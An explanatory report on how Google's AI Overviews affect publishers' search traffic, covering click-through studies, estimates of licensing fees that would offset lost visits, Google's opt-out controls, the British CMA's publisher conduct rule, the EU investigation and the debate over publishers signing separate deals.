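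Ahrefs, which also sells tools for search marketing, reached a similar conclusion when it compared 150,000 search terms that triggered an Overview with 150,000 informational terms that did not. Its *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* reports that in December 2025 the top page's average click-through rate was 58 per cent lower where an Overview appeared. However, Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found that rates on affected searches recovered slightly in January and February 2026. Seer, a marketing agency, had predicted a further decline.

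In an older study from 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the browsing of a panel of adults instead of search terms. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the full results. About 18 per cent of the panel's searches produced an Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Only 1 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on a source it cited, so being cited brought publishers very few readers.

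The gap in the Pew data remained after the researchers adjusted for features of the searches, but they do not claim that Overviews caused it. Google decides which searches get an Overview, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the company does not publish its criteria. Someone who types "forbes" wants the Forbes website and will almost certainly click, while someone who asks how old an actor is may need only an extract. If Google shows Overviews more often for the second kind of search, pages with Overviews would get fewer clicks even if nobody read the Overviews.

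In new Search Console data from ten sites, links in AI Overviews and AI Mode had less than half the click-through rate of ordinary web results (Southern, 2026, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*). Six days later, *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (Southern, 2026) reported that when the same pages were compared, the AI links had a higher click-through rate for every type of page except homepages. Both results can be true because the mix of searches affects the averages. People who search for a site by name click its homepage very often, which raises the average for ordinary results. Neither result measures how many clicks the AI answer prevented.

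### Studies that can separate cause from coincidence

To measure the effect of Overviews, Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University used a browser extension to compare similar searches with and without them. Their registered plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026) was to randomly assign about 1,500 people to ordinary Google Search, a version with the AI summaries hidden, or a version that steered them to AI Mode. The published comparison of the first two groups covers 1,065 desktop Chrome users, according to PPC Land. The researchers tracked their browsing for two weeks in early 2026.

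When an Overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8 per cent and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5 per cent, according to the researchers' article in ProMarket. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches people made did not change, so Google's advertising lost nothing measurable in the experiment. PPC Land reports that the Overviews did not improve people's experience of searching.

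The participants had agreed to install an extension, so they may differ from typical users, and the experiment did not include phones. But it randomly assigned who saw the Overviews, so differences in the kinds of searches can't explain the result.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied far more visits, but without an experiment. Google made Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers compared the monthly visits that search engines sent to the English and German versions of about 500,000 articles, and to the English and French versions of about 530,000.

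In the five months before May 2024, visits to the different versions rose and fell together. Over the next eight months, the English articles lost 5.45 per cent of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82 per cent relative to the French. The researchers estimated the loss at about 100 million visits a month. A general decline in Wikipedia use would not produce this gap, because it would have affected all three editions.

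These losses are smaller than the experiment's 39.8 per cent, but they are averages over all search visits to English Wikipedia, most of which Overviews could not have affected. About 40 per cent of the site's traffic comes from the United States, and Google has about 90 per cent of the search market, so American Google searches account for roughly 36 per cent of the visits. If Overviews appeared on a third of those searches and cut clicks by 40 per cent, total search visits would fall by just under 5 per cent. This rough estimate ignores other countries, but it suggests the two studies are compatible. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan add that ordinary publishers may lose more than Wikipedia.

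The experiment also makes it unlikely that AI Overviews alone caused Forbes's 59 per cent fall. Even if every visit to Forbes had come from a search with an Overview, a loss of 39.8 per cent would not explain the fall, and Overviews were already standard in the United States in October 2024, the month used for comparison. In 2024 Google also began demoting commercial pages that outside companies produced for well-known news sites, and Forbes's product recommendations lost much of their visibility. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but Overviews were standard for only the last of those three years. Publishers have good evidence that AI answers reduce their traffic, but they tend to blame AI for the whole decline.

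### Google's claim about better clicks

Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had been fairly stable over the year and that their average quality had risen. She counted a click as a quality click if the user did not quickly return to the results. In December 2026 Nick Fox, the senior vice president in charge of Search, said that searches had grown faster in the third quarter than at any time in five years. In *Why Google’s search chief insists AI is the ‘best thing that’s ever happened’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fox also says that Google has "teams and teams of people" making sure links are visible in AI answers.

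The average quality of visits can rise without any publisher gaining readers, even while audiences shrink. If an Overview supplies a fact that many people used to look up on a page, those people stop visiting, and a larger share of the remaining visitors stay to read. The short visits were valuable to Forbes because people who looked up the richest person in the world also saw advertisements.

A site that loses 39.8 per cent of its clicks would have to earn 66 per cent more from each remaining click to make up for the loss, which is unlikely if it sells advertising by the page view.

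Growth in searches could also make up for a lower click-through rate, as Google suggests. The experiment found no such growth, although two weeks may be too short for people to change their habits. Google could settle much of the argument by publishing the number of clicks it sends to news sites each month, but it hasn't.

Fox said that Google does not show an AI response for every search, and that for news the best response is to visit a website and read "deep reporting". If Google follows that principle, breaking news should lose fewer clicks than reference material such as Forbes's rankings. Advanced Web Ranking's 43 per cent figure covers all kinds of searches, so it may be too high for a newspaper and too low for a site full of lists and explanations.

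### How many clicks a top-ranked page loses

The July 2026 figures make it possible to estimate the loss for a page that ranks first in 100,000 desktop searches.

| | Searches | Click-through rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an AI Overview | 57,000 | 20.02% | 11,411 |
| With an AI Overview | 43,000 | 9.69% | 4,167 |
| Total | 100,000 | 15.58% | 15,578 |

If no search had an Overview and the higher rate applied throughout, the page would receive 20,020 clicks, so it loses 4,442 clicks, or 22 per cent.

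This calculation assumes that the 43,000 searches with an Overview would otherwise have had the same click-through rate as the rest. Advanced Web Ranking finds the highest rates for searches for a particular site. If few of those trigger an Overview, 20.02 per cent is too high a baseline for searches with one. With a baseline of 15 per cent for those searches, the page would lose only 2,283 clicks, or 13 per cent. The baseline could also be too low, if Google shows Overviews mainly for difficult questions that once sent people to several websites.

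The experiment provides a second estimate. If 43,000 searches would have had a click rate of 20.02 per cent without an Overview, and the Overview removes 39.8 per cent of those clicks, the page loses about 3,426 clicks, or 17 per cent. This estimate still relies on the same baseline, and it applies an average for all ordinary results to the first result.

Newer figures suggest that either click-through rates or the data on them changed a great deal later in the year. Goodwin (2026), in *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*, reports a study in which the first result's click-through rate fell by 88 per cent on desktop but only 3 per cent on phones. The second result now has a higher rate on desktop than the first. People are unlikely to have begun skipping the top link in such numbers, so part of the change may come from how Google counts. Search Console has given every link in an Overview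 the Overview's own position, which is often the first, and people rarely click those links. A logging error in Search Console also affected comparisons for the second quarter, according to *Google Desktop CTR Fell In Q2 While Mobile Rose, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026). The 22 per cent figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate for July.

### The fee that would replace the loss

The break-even fee is the number of lost visits multiplied by the income from each visit. A hypothetical publisher whose pages rank first in 500 million desktop searches a year would get about 100 million visits without Overviews. The table gives the annual fee it would need at three levels of income per visit, all of them assumed because publishers seldom disclose this figure.

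| Estimate of the loss | Visits lost | At 2 cents a visit | At 5 cents | At 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for English Wikipedia | 5 million | $100,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 17%, from the experiment | 17.1 million | $340,000 | $860,000 | $1.7 million |
| 22%, from the July figures | 22.2 million | $440,000 | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |

A fee of $3 million a year would cover every loss in the table. It would be in line with the "single figure millions" that The Guardian and the Financial Times reportedly receive, and would match what Tobitt says the Indian Express Group may earn from OpenAI. On these assumptions, Google could afford to cover the losses of publishers this size, and may already be doing so for some of them.

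Forbes would need a far larger fee to break even. If its October 2025 loss of 108 million visits a month lasted a year, and each visit had earned 2 cents, it would lose about $26 million. Even if Overviews caused only a third of that loss, the break-even fee would be almost $9 million a year. Forbes's actual fee is secret, so how close it comes to that amount is unknown.

The fee also has to reflect changes in Search. If the share of desktop searches with an Overview rose from 43 to 60 per cent, the loss in the July calculation would grow from 22 to 31 per cent, and the publisher would need a fee 40 per cent larger to cover it. Advanced Web Ranking says the effect of Overviews can change within weeks, but the pilot agreements reportedly last two years.

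### Whether Google News fees can make up for losses in Search

A large enough fee from Google News could replace the income a publisher lost because Google Search sent it fewer readers, but nothing known about the pilot ties the fee to that loss. Computing reported at the launch that the new article overviews would appear only on partners' Google News pages, not in Search. Two newspapers could therefore receive the same fee for equally useful articles, even if one had lost three times as many search visits as the other.

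Joining the pilot does not appear to stop the losses from AI Overviews either. Google has not said that it shows fewer AI Overviews for partners' articles, and a publisher that wants to keep its work out of AI answers has to use a separate control. If the loss is the same whether or not a publisher signs, it is a poor reason to refuse the money. The relevant comparison is between the fee and what the publisher gives up by signing, including visits lost to story previews and the value of any training or grounding rights in the contract. A $1 million fee could be worth accepting on that basis and still leave the publisher worse off than before AI Overviews existed.

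The other Google scheme, the AI contribution pilot, is more directly tied to the cause of the loss because it pays for content that Google uses in AI answers, but the known payments are much too small to make up for it. If a site gets half its visits from Google Search and loses 17 per cent of that search traffic, its advertising revenue would fall by about 8.5 per cent. Several participants reportedly receive about 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue, which would replace little more than 1 per cent of that loss.

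A fee also can't replace what a visit might have led to later. Someone who looks up the billionaires list may sign up for a newsletter and, a few years later, buy a ticket to a Forbes conference. The calculation above counts only the few cents Forbes earns from the first visit. Forbes's events and clubs depend on people knowing and trusting its name, so the company has reason to care how prominently Google displays that name as well as how much Google pays.

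## What happens to publishers that refuse or opt out

A publisher that declines the News AI pilot goes without the fee, but Google's AI answers can still draw on its articles. Google includes sites in AI Overviews and AI Mode by default, and it maintains that it may train models on public web pages unless a publisher opts out. To keep its articles out of the AI answers, a publisher has to use separate controls, each of which has a drawback.

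### Why refusing Google is harder than refusing another AI company

When CNN and Perplexity failed to agree terms in November 2025, CNN lost a possible fee but presumably very few readers. A publisher in a dispute with Google has more to lose, because Google buys its content and also supplies much of its audience. Google handles 90 per cent of general searches in the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Kennedys, so no other search engine could replace the visits it sends.

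Publishers also depend on Google's Discover feed. PPC Land cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers by NewzDash, which tracks how news sites perform in Google. It found that Discover supplied about two-thirds of Google's traffic to news organisations in late 2025. That traffic can fall sharply when Google updates its ranking systems, and after an update that December, some publishers reported losing 70 to 85 per cent of their daily visitors.

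There is no sign that Google was punishing anyone. But a publisher whose visits collapsed a week after it refused a contract couldn't tell whether the refusal or a routine update caused the drop, so fear of retaliation can influence a negotiation even if Google never retaliates.

Google has much less to lose than a newspaper that opts out. In Google's own experiment, removing European news from search results had no significant effect on the company's advertising revenue.

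### The controls and what each one stops

A publisher's oldest option is to block Googlebot, the crawler that collects pages for Google Search, with an instruction in the site's robots.txt file. Google uses those pages for AI as well as ordinary search results, so blocking the crawler cuts off both. The European Publishers Council, a lobby group for media companies, told the British competition regulator that this "is not commercially viable for most publishers".

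A milder option is the "nosnippet" tag, which removes the extract under a headline in search results and keeps the page's text out of AI Overviews. The CMA had seen evidence that the tag was likely to lower a publisher's ranking and reduce its traffic, according to its *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*. Until June 2026, a publisher could leave AI Overviews only by risking its position in ordinary search.

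Google-Extended is also a robots.txt instruction, but it doesn't stop Googlebot from visiting. It tells Google not to use the pages for training or for grounding answers in products outside Search, such as the Gemini app. AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of Search, so they can still draw on the pages. A publisher can't use Google-Extended to refuse training while letting Gemini cite its articles, because the setting covers both. Publishers asked for separate controls, but Google objected that publishers would then get traffic from AI answers while withholding the material needed to produce them.

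The newest control, a setting in Search Console, lets a site owner exclude a whole site or one section of it from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover. The site's links disappear from those features along with its text, usually within a few days. Google began testing the setting in June 2026, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* reports that it took effect on 17 June, at first only for British sites.

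A site that opts out keeps its ordinary search results and its place in the Discover feed, but the opt-out setting does not cover the Gemini app, as 9to5Google reported. It doesn't affect training either. Google says on its help page, *Search generative AI control*, that it does not use the setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, but that it may still use an excluded site's text to help its search systems understand language.

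| Control | Ordinary search | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini app | Training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Stops Google from reading the pages | Stops use of newly published pages | Stops use of newly crawled pages | Stops use of newly crawled pages | Most visits from Google Search |
| Google-Extended | No effect | No effect on answers | Stops grounding | Stops future training | Links and mentions in Gemini |
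| Search Console control | No effect, according to Google | Stops grounding and links | No effect | No effect | All visits from AI features in Search and Discover |

A publisher that wants to stay in ordinary search but opt out of all of Google's AI products needs both Google-Extended and the Search Console control. Neither removes what existing models have already learned from its articles.

The controls apply to pages that Google's crawlers collect, so they also have little effect on articles that a pilot partner sends to Google directly through an API. A contract governs how Google can use those articles, and a partner that wants limits has to negotiate them before it signs.

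#### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

Opting out through Search Console may hurt publishers more as Google rearranges its results pages. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Google had begun placing Top Stories, its long-standing row of current news articles, inside AI Overviews. The analyst Shehata told readers that opting out would "likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews". Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not confirmed this and that its help page did not cover the case.

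If Shehata is right, a newspaper that opts out of Google's AI answers could lose its place in a feature that existed years before AI Overviews. Publishers that opt out would lose more if Google moved more of its ordinary features into those answers.

### What the British regulator ordered

Google created the new control under pressure from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set binding rules for the company's conduct. On 28 January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google let publishers opt out of AI answers while remaining in ordinary search. Google said the same day that it was exploring the idea.

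Two weeks later Google's Sulina Connal called the work a "huge engineering project", Tobitt reported. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, was sceptical, pointing out that Google was planning to spend "literally a trillion dollars on chips and power". Google began testing the control on 3 June, the day the CMA made its rule final and less than four months after Connal's speech.

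The regulator calls the rule the Publisher Conduct Requirement. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets out Google's main duties:

- **Controls.** Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding, both inside Search and in products such as Gemini. For grounding inside Search, they must be able to withhold a single directory or page.
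- **No workarounds.** Google must not get withheld pages from another source in order to evade a publisher's choice.
- **Data.** Google must give publishers clear figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features.
- **Attribution.** Google must take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately, and give people a clear way to reach it.
- **No retaliation.** Google must not penalise publishers for using the controls, for example by lowering their pages in ordinary results.

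The rule defines a publisher as anyone, in any country, who puts content on the web, but Google's duties on controls, data and attribution cover only what it shows to people in the United Kingdom. CNN can therefore use the rule to keep its articles out of AI Overviews in London, but not in New York.

The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gave Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers withhold single pages. The rule runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it. It is not yet clear whether Google met every part of the December deadline. Google has to send the CMA a compliance report every six months in the first year, and the CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary.

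#### What the CMA refused to require

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and still allow the search one. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA explains that separate crawlers would work about as well as better controls but would probably cost much more. It also decided not to make Google offer separate settings for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher must opt out of both or neither.

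The workaround ban has an exception for open-source datasets. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to obtain withheld articles through them, as long as the people who compiled them got the content legally. Publishers objected that the legal status of many such datasets is disputed. The CMA replied that the datasets are available to anyone, and that its rule concerns only what Google gains from its position in search.

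The CMA strengthened the rule on training. Its first draft let Google continue to fine-tune the models behind AI search features on articles from publishers that had opted out of grounding. Publishers warned that Google could then replace grounding with fine-tuning. The final rule covers fine-tuning too. Google told the CMA that it could leave withheld pages out of future fine-tuning but could not remove text it had already added.

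#### Whether Google has to pay

The rule does not require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers had asked the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, including payment, because AI Overviews are so prominent that opting out of them might not be realistic. The CMA answered that the new controls would help correct the imbalance in bargaining power. It promised to monitor whether publishers secure fair payment and, if necessary, to work on "a fair exchange of value". It later told a parliamentary committee that this could include "work on payment for content if needed".

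The CMA argues that a publisher can charge for its content only if it can withhold it. Before June 2026, Google could use an article in AI Overviews with or without a deal, so it had little reason to pay for that use. The CMA said the controls would put news organisations "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". That depends on whether Google believes they would leave AI Overviews, and therefore on how much they would lose by leaving.

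### The argument over using the opt-out

Some people in the industry want publishers to test the control even if they lose some traffic. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that publishing executives at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London on 30 June heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them used it. Panellist Eugene Huang, co-founder of Prorata, an AI company that sponsored the panel, called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" but acknowledged that it did not give publishers everything they wanted.

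The panel also included Owen Meredith, who directs public policy at the Daily Mail. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that by the autumn, the Daily Mail and the review site Trusted Reviews were among the publishers waiting for figures on clicks before testing the control.

Google launched new Search Console reports on the same day as the control. They showed impressions, meaning how often a site appeared in AI features, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Impressions alone are a poor basis for deciding whether to opt out, because a newspaper that appeared in a million AI answers might have received 50,000 visits from them or 500.

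How much traffic a publisher loses by opting out depends on how often people click the sources cited in AI Overviews. In the July 2026 estimates used earlier to calculate lost visits, a page that ranked first in 100,000 desktop searches received about 15,600 clicks on its ordinary link, and 43,000 of those searches produced an Overview. In Pew's 2025 panel, people clicked a cited source on 1 per cent of visits to results pages with an Overview. At that rate, all the cited sources together would receive 430 clicks, so a publisher that opted out would lose at most 430, or less than 3 per cent of its ordinary clicks. If the true rate were 5 per cent and the publisher received all of those clicks, it would lose 2,150, or about 14 per cent.

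The publisher's potential gain is less certain. If it leaves, Google can still write the Overview from other sites, and Google warns publishers on its help page that the remaining content "may appear similar to yours". Readers would still get an answer without clicking, and the publisher would lose its link in that answer. In the July estimate, Overviews reduced the page's clicks by about 4,400. The page would recover most of them only if enough other sites also left for Google to stop showing the Overview.

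Publishers as a group could therefore benefit from opting out even if each would lose by doing so alone. A publisher with an exclusive is in a better position because Google may have no other source for the answer, at least until others rewrite the story. Control over single pages, due in March 2027, would let a newspaper withhold an investigation while leaving its routine reports in AI answers. The CMA argues that finer controls will let more publishers use the opt-out, since few can realistically withdraw their whole site.

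#### What the new data can show

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list impressions, clicks and the click-through rate as figures Google should supply separately from those for ordinary search. Google should also label visits from AI features so that a publisher can check whether those visitors read another article or subscribe. Southern's comparison of click-through rates at ten sites, which used new Search Console data, suggests that some site owners have begun to receive click figures.

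The figures can combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, although many publishers asked for separate ones. Google told the CMA that people increasingly move between the two and that separate figures would be too volatile to be useful. A publisher may therefore be unable to tell if AI Overviews sends it many visits and AI Mode almost none. Even if it could tell, it could not opt out of AI Mode alone.

Click data also can't show how many people would have visited without the AI answer. A publisher could investigate this by excluding one section of its site, such as recipes, for a month and comparing its search visits with those of a similar section. This would measure the effect of opting out while competitors stay in. The test is inexpensive and reversible, which supports those who urge publishers to try it. But a site that relies on a few large sections may not be able to spare one, and the test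 would have to run long enough to rule out the effects of Google's frequent updates.

### The reported penalties for publishers that refuse

Two press reports from late June 2026 describe pressure on publishers, one on those that opt out of AI Overviews and the other on those that decline the pilot.

#### Exclusion from the pilot

In the article about the summit, Tobitt wrote that Google had "reportedly threatened to exclude" publishers from its pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews, a claim from a New York Post report of 26 June. A line above the article goes further, stating that publishers "can't opt out of AI indexing" under the new deals. In both versions, a publisher that opts out can't receive the fee.

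Ponsford reports that the deals offered to British publishers include grounding and AI Mode. This makes the claim more credible, because Google would be unlikely to pay to use articles in AI Mode and then let the publisher withhold them. However, both reports describe offered terms, not signed contracts.

The condition would have a less obvious drawback for publishers. A newspaper that signed could no longer test the opt-out to learn what its absence from AI answers is worth, and it might have to renew the contract two years later without that information.

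#### Loss of the Google News fee

The Information's June report on training rights also said, citing the same unnamed source, that publishers outside the pilot would eventually lose their annual Google News fee. According to PYMNTS, the report said this was because Google plans to end the older programme altogether. The description of that programme fits News Showcase.

If refusing the pilot also ended a publisher's Showcase payments, the publisher would have more reason to sign. Suppose a newspaper earns £1 million a year from Showcase, and Google offers £2 million for a pilot agreement that would replace it. If the newspaper could refuse and keep Showcase, signing would bring it an extra £1 million. If refusing ended Showcase, signing would leave it £2 million better off than refusing, even though Google's offer was the same.

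Google did not address the fee or the opt-out in its statement to The Information, but it told Press Gazette that it was still renewing Showcase agreements.

#### Whether either condition still applied after October

Google does not appear to have mentioned conditions on the opt-out when it announced the expansion to 400 publications, and neither did CNN or Reach when they announced their deals. The expansion is therefore not evidence for or against the reported exclusion. Google might have dropped the condition during negotiations or put it in every contract.

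Google's help page for publishers still described Showcase in August 2026, and the December help page on AI features still named it, according to Schwartz, so the programme had not ended two months after the expansion. But The Information's source said only that publishers would lose the Showcase fee "eventually", and Google could end the programme gradually by letting agreements expire. A renewed Showcase contract for a publisher that had refused the pilot would be good evidence against the report, but no such case is public.

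### Whether such conditions would break the British rule

The ban on retaliation took effect on 3 December 2026, so it did not apply to anything Google said to publishers in June. It could apply to a condition that remains in force after that date.

The case against an exclusion condition is that Google is not allowed to penalise publishers for using the controls, and losing access to a paid programme for using them is a penalty. The CMA's notice also says that one legal purpose of the rule is to prevent Google from "requiring or incentivising publishers" to accept its AI features alongside ordinary search, and a fee that depends on staying in AI Overviews is an incentive.

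The wording of the ban ends with the phrase "in general search outside of search generative AI features". If that phrase limits the whole sentence, the ban covers the ranking and appearance of search results, not payment schemes. The CMA's notes support this reading, stating that Google does not break the ban if it promotes the benefits of its AI features or "negotiates an agreement" with a publisher about that publisher's use of the controls. A deal to pay a newspaper for staying in AI Overviews is such an agreement.

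This exception follows from the CMA's theory that the opt-out should give publishers something to sell, because Google must then be allowed to buy it. The reported exclusion would therefore probably be lawful in Britain as a term of a new commercial offer. A publisher could still argue that Google does not "negotiate" when it presents take-it-or-leave-it terms, as Ponsford says it did. The notes are only the CMA's interpretation, and the CMA can revise them.

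Ending an existing fee looks more like a punishment than withholding a new one, but according to the report, publishers would lose the Showcase fee for declining the pilot, whether or not they had used the controls. Google could also say that it was closing an old product for everyone. The publisher's case would be stronger if Google renewed Showcase for publishers that stayed in AI Overviews but not for those that had left.

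Publishers have clearer protection in search results. Google may not introduce a ranking signal, or remove features such as extracts, to disadvantage publishers that opt out. The CMA added this ban because publishers might fear that Google would rank their pages lower in other countries if they opted out in Britain. A separate rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, even inside AI features. The CMA told publishers at a meeting that this rule would stop Google from favouring those with commercial deals. If so, joining the pilot can't raise a publisher's ranking in Britain.

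The retaliation ban depends on Google's purpose, which weakens it. The CMA accepts that an opt-out may indirectly affect rankings in ways Google can't control. A publisher that drops from second place to fifth can't tell why, so it relies on the CMA to get Google's internal records.

The CMA also plans to treat new deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that its rule is working. This could be misleading if Google pays publishers only when they give up the opt-out, because new deals would then reduce the number of publishers free to use it. To find out whether the deals include that condition, the CMA would have to read the contracts, which it has the power to demand.

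### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal competition investigation into Google's use of online content for AI on 9 December 2025, the day before Google launched the News AI pilot. Independent publishers had complained the previous June. The Commission is examining whether Google used articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers appropriately or letting them refuse, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos and whether it disadvantaged rival AI developers, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) explains.

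Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the question was whether Google "may have imposed unfair terms and conditions" on publishers and creators, the German broadcaster DW reported. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", according to Fortune (2025).

The Commission's investigation has no legal deadline. The CMA still treated it as open in its June 2026 decision, and the Commission does not appear to have announced an outcome since. Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

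The Commission is asking about payment, which the British rule leaves to negotiation. The Commission can also judge what Google did before any opt-out existed, whereas the CMA's rule applies only from its start date. If Google offered the Search Console control across the European Union, that would address part of the complaint from then on, but it would not settle whether Google should have paid for the articles it used in AI Overviews while publishers could refuse only by damaging their place in Search.

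## Criticism of the outlets that signed, and their replies

Almost nobody has publicly criticised the publications that joined the News AI pilot in October 2026. Katz comes closest in the column on CNN, asking whether the deal's cost is "even more substantial" than the money suggests. No newsroom union, trade body or rival publisher appears to have condemned CNN, Axios, Forbes or Reach for signing.

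The deals themselves have drawn more criticism. Five days after the launch, Buttle (2025), in *Google’s AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, called them "largely superficial commercial agreements" and urged the industry to fight against them as the norm. In August 2026 Ponsford quoted two more critics, Jason Kint of the trade body Digital Content Next and Madhav Chinnappa, who helped manage Google's publisher partnerships for 13 years. Both thought the deals were bad for the industry in the long run, but neither blamed a particular publisher.

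All three made their case in Press Gazette, which has a small stake in the argument. By October it was an associate member of the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), a group of publishers seeking common standards for AI licensing.

Other complaints are about Google rather than its partners. Jessie Willms, who co-founded a newsletter for journalists about search, told CJR of a growing feeling that Google is "not a partner but a competitor". She was describing how editors see the company, and did not fault anyone for taking its money. The "fig leaf" criticism that Davies and Guaglione reported was about the AI contribution pilot.

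### Separate deals and collective bargaining

An unnamed adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that Google was practising "divide and rule". The argument is that Google needs journalism from the industry as a whole but can manage without any single newspaper, so publishers that refused together could demand more than one negotiating alone. Each separate deal makes a joint refusal less likely, so the signers reduce what all publishers can earn, including themselves.

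The adviser compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In Ponsford's version, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

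"There is no upside to saying no," the adviser said, because "your competitors have already caved." This reasoning depends on rivals having signed, so it doesn't describe a true prisoner's dilemma, in which a publisher would want to sign even if it were certain that its rivals would refuse. The table shows invented annual returns for a newspaper that can sign for £2 million or hold out for a collective deal worth £3 million.

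| | Rivals refuse | Rivals sign |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper refuses | £3m | £0 |
| The newspaper signs | £2.3m, including some extra traffic | £2m |

With these figures, the newspaper should refuse if its rivals refuse and sign if they sign. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and convincing each other that they will refuse would be enough to keep publishers from signing. If the only signer could earn £4 million, perhaps by winning its rivals' readers, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and preventing publishers from signing would require a law or a penalty. The adviser described the traffic at stake as small, which suggests a stag hunt.

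Either way, the argument assumes that publishers could win a better deal together, which they have done where a law supported them. Australia's 2021 bargaining code threatened platforms with compulsory arbitration, and Google and Facebook then signed deals with many publishers, including an association of small country newspapers that bargained as a group. In Canada, Google agreed in 2023 to pay C$100 million a year into a single fund for news organisations. But collective pressure fails against a company that would rather do without news. Facebook's owner, Meta, responded to the Canadian law by blocking news on its services, and in 2024 it said it would not renew its Australian deals.

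A voluntary coalition has less power than a law, and competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a customer can break competition rules. The Australian country newspapers needed the competition regulator's permission to negotiate together.

Separate deals may do the most harm by weakening the case for legislation. In 2024, California agreed with Google on a package for local journalism and an AI programme, and dropped a bill that would have made Google share revenue with publishers. Common Dreams put the package at $250 million, and the opinion article called Google the "sole winner". Ponsford sees a similar danger in Britain, where publishers' right to opt out of AI answers will matter little if most of them sign it away.

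The Guardian and the Financial Times can answer that they are pursuing both individual and collective deals. They helped found SPUR in February 2026, the month the Financial Times announced its Google deal. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reported that more than 40 new members had joined by 13 October, the day Reach's Google deal became public. Tobitt also quoted Eugene Huang, the Prorata co-founder who had urged publishers to try the opt-out, as saying that combining SPUR membership with separate deals was "probably a smart move". Chinnappa also considers an individual deal compatible with a collective one.

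SPUR's members do not break its rules by signing with Google, because the coalition is not a boycott. According to CJR, one of its aims is to reduce "friction" in licensing deals. In June it proposed a standard format for AI companies to report how they use articles. Josh Muncke of The Economist, which has joined the coalition, expects the hard part to be getting the companies to supply the data. Publishers that signed with Google could have asked it to adopt the format as a condition of their contracts, but none has said that it did so.

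Chinnappa would avoid that problem by having publishers block AI crawlers together and sell access through a shared API for a subscription fee. They could then count requests themselves, without relying on the AI companies. The pilot may make this plan harder, because Google would have little reason to subscribe to a shared feed for articles it already receives directly from its partners. Whether it does depends on how many partners supply articles directly and whether their contracts let them withdraw to join a collective scheme. The reported 90-day exit clause suggests at least some could leave quickly.

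### Secret prices

According to Ponsford, the British agreements include non-disclosure clauses, so each publisher knows only its own fee, while Google knows what it pays all of them. A newspaper offered £500,000 may accept without knowing that a similar newspaper received £1 million. Critics conclude that this secrecy keeps the market price low.

The premise is sound, and Google's size makes the imbalance worse. Google received £21.5 billion of British advertising spending in 2025, according to Press Gazette's analysis, while news brands and magazines received £1.1 billion. Buttle told the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, that publishers face "a handful of players with endless resources".

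The conclusion is less certain, because secrecy can also help an individual publisher. Google might agree to pay one newspaper £1 million more if no one else will find out, but refuse if 399 other publications would demand the same. Disclosing the prices would probably help publishers with weak offers and might lower the fees of the best negotiators. Without the contracts, nobody outside Google can tell how much the fees for similar publications differ.

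None of the signers appears to have defended the secrecy in public. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, has come closest to explaining how a publisher judges an offer, though he was discussing an agreement with OpenAI. He told CJR in August 2026 that a publisher accepts an offer if the price feels fair. That is a reasonable basis for selling, but a publisher that can't compare prices has little besides that feeling to judge an offer by.

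Buttle also objects to the form of payment. He wants Google to pay each time it uses an article in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini, and warns that publishers otherwise risk getting an "arbitrary and flat fee" while Google keeps the gains from growing use. This objection matters only if use grows during the contract.

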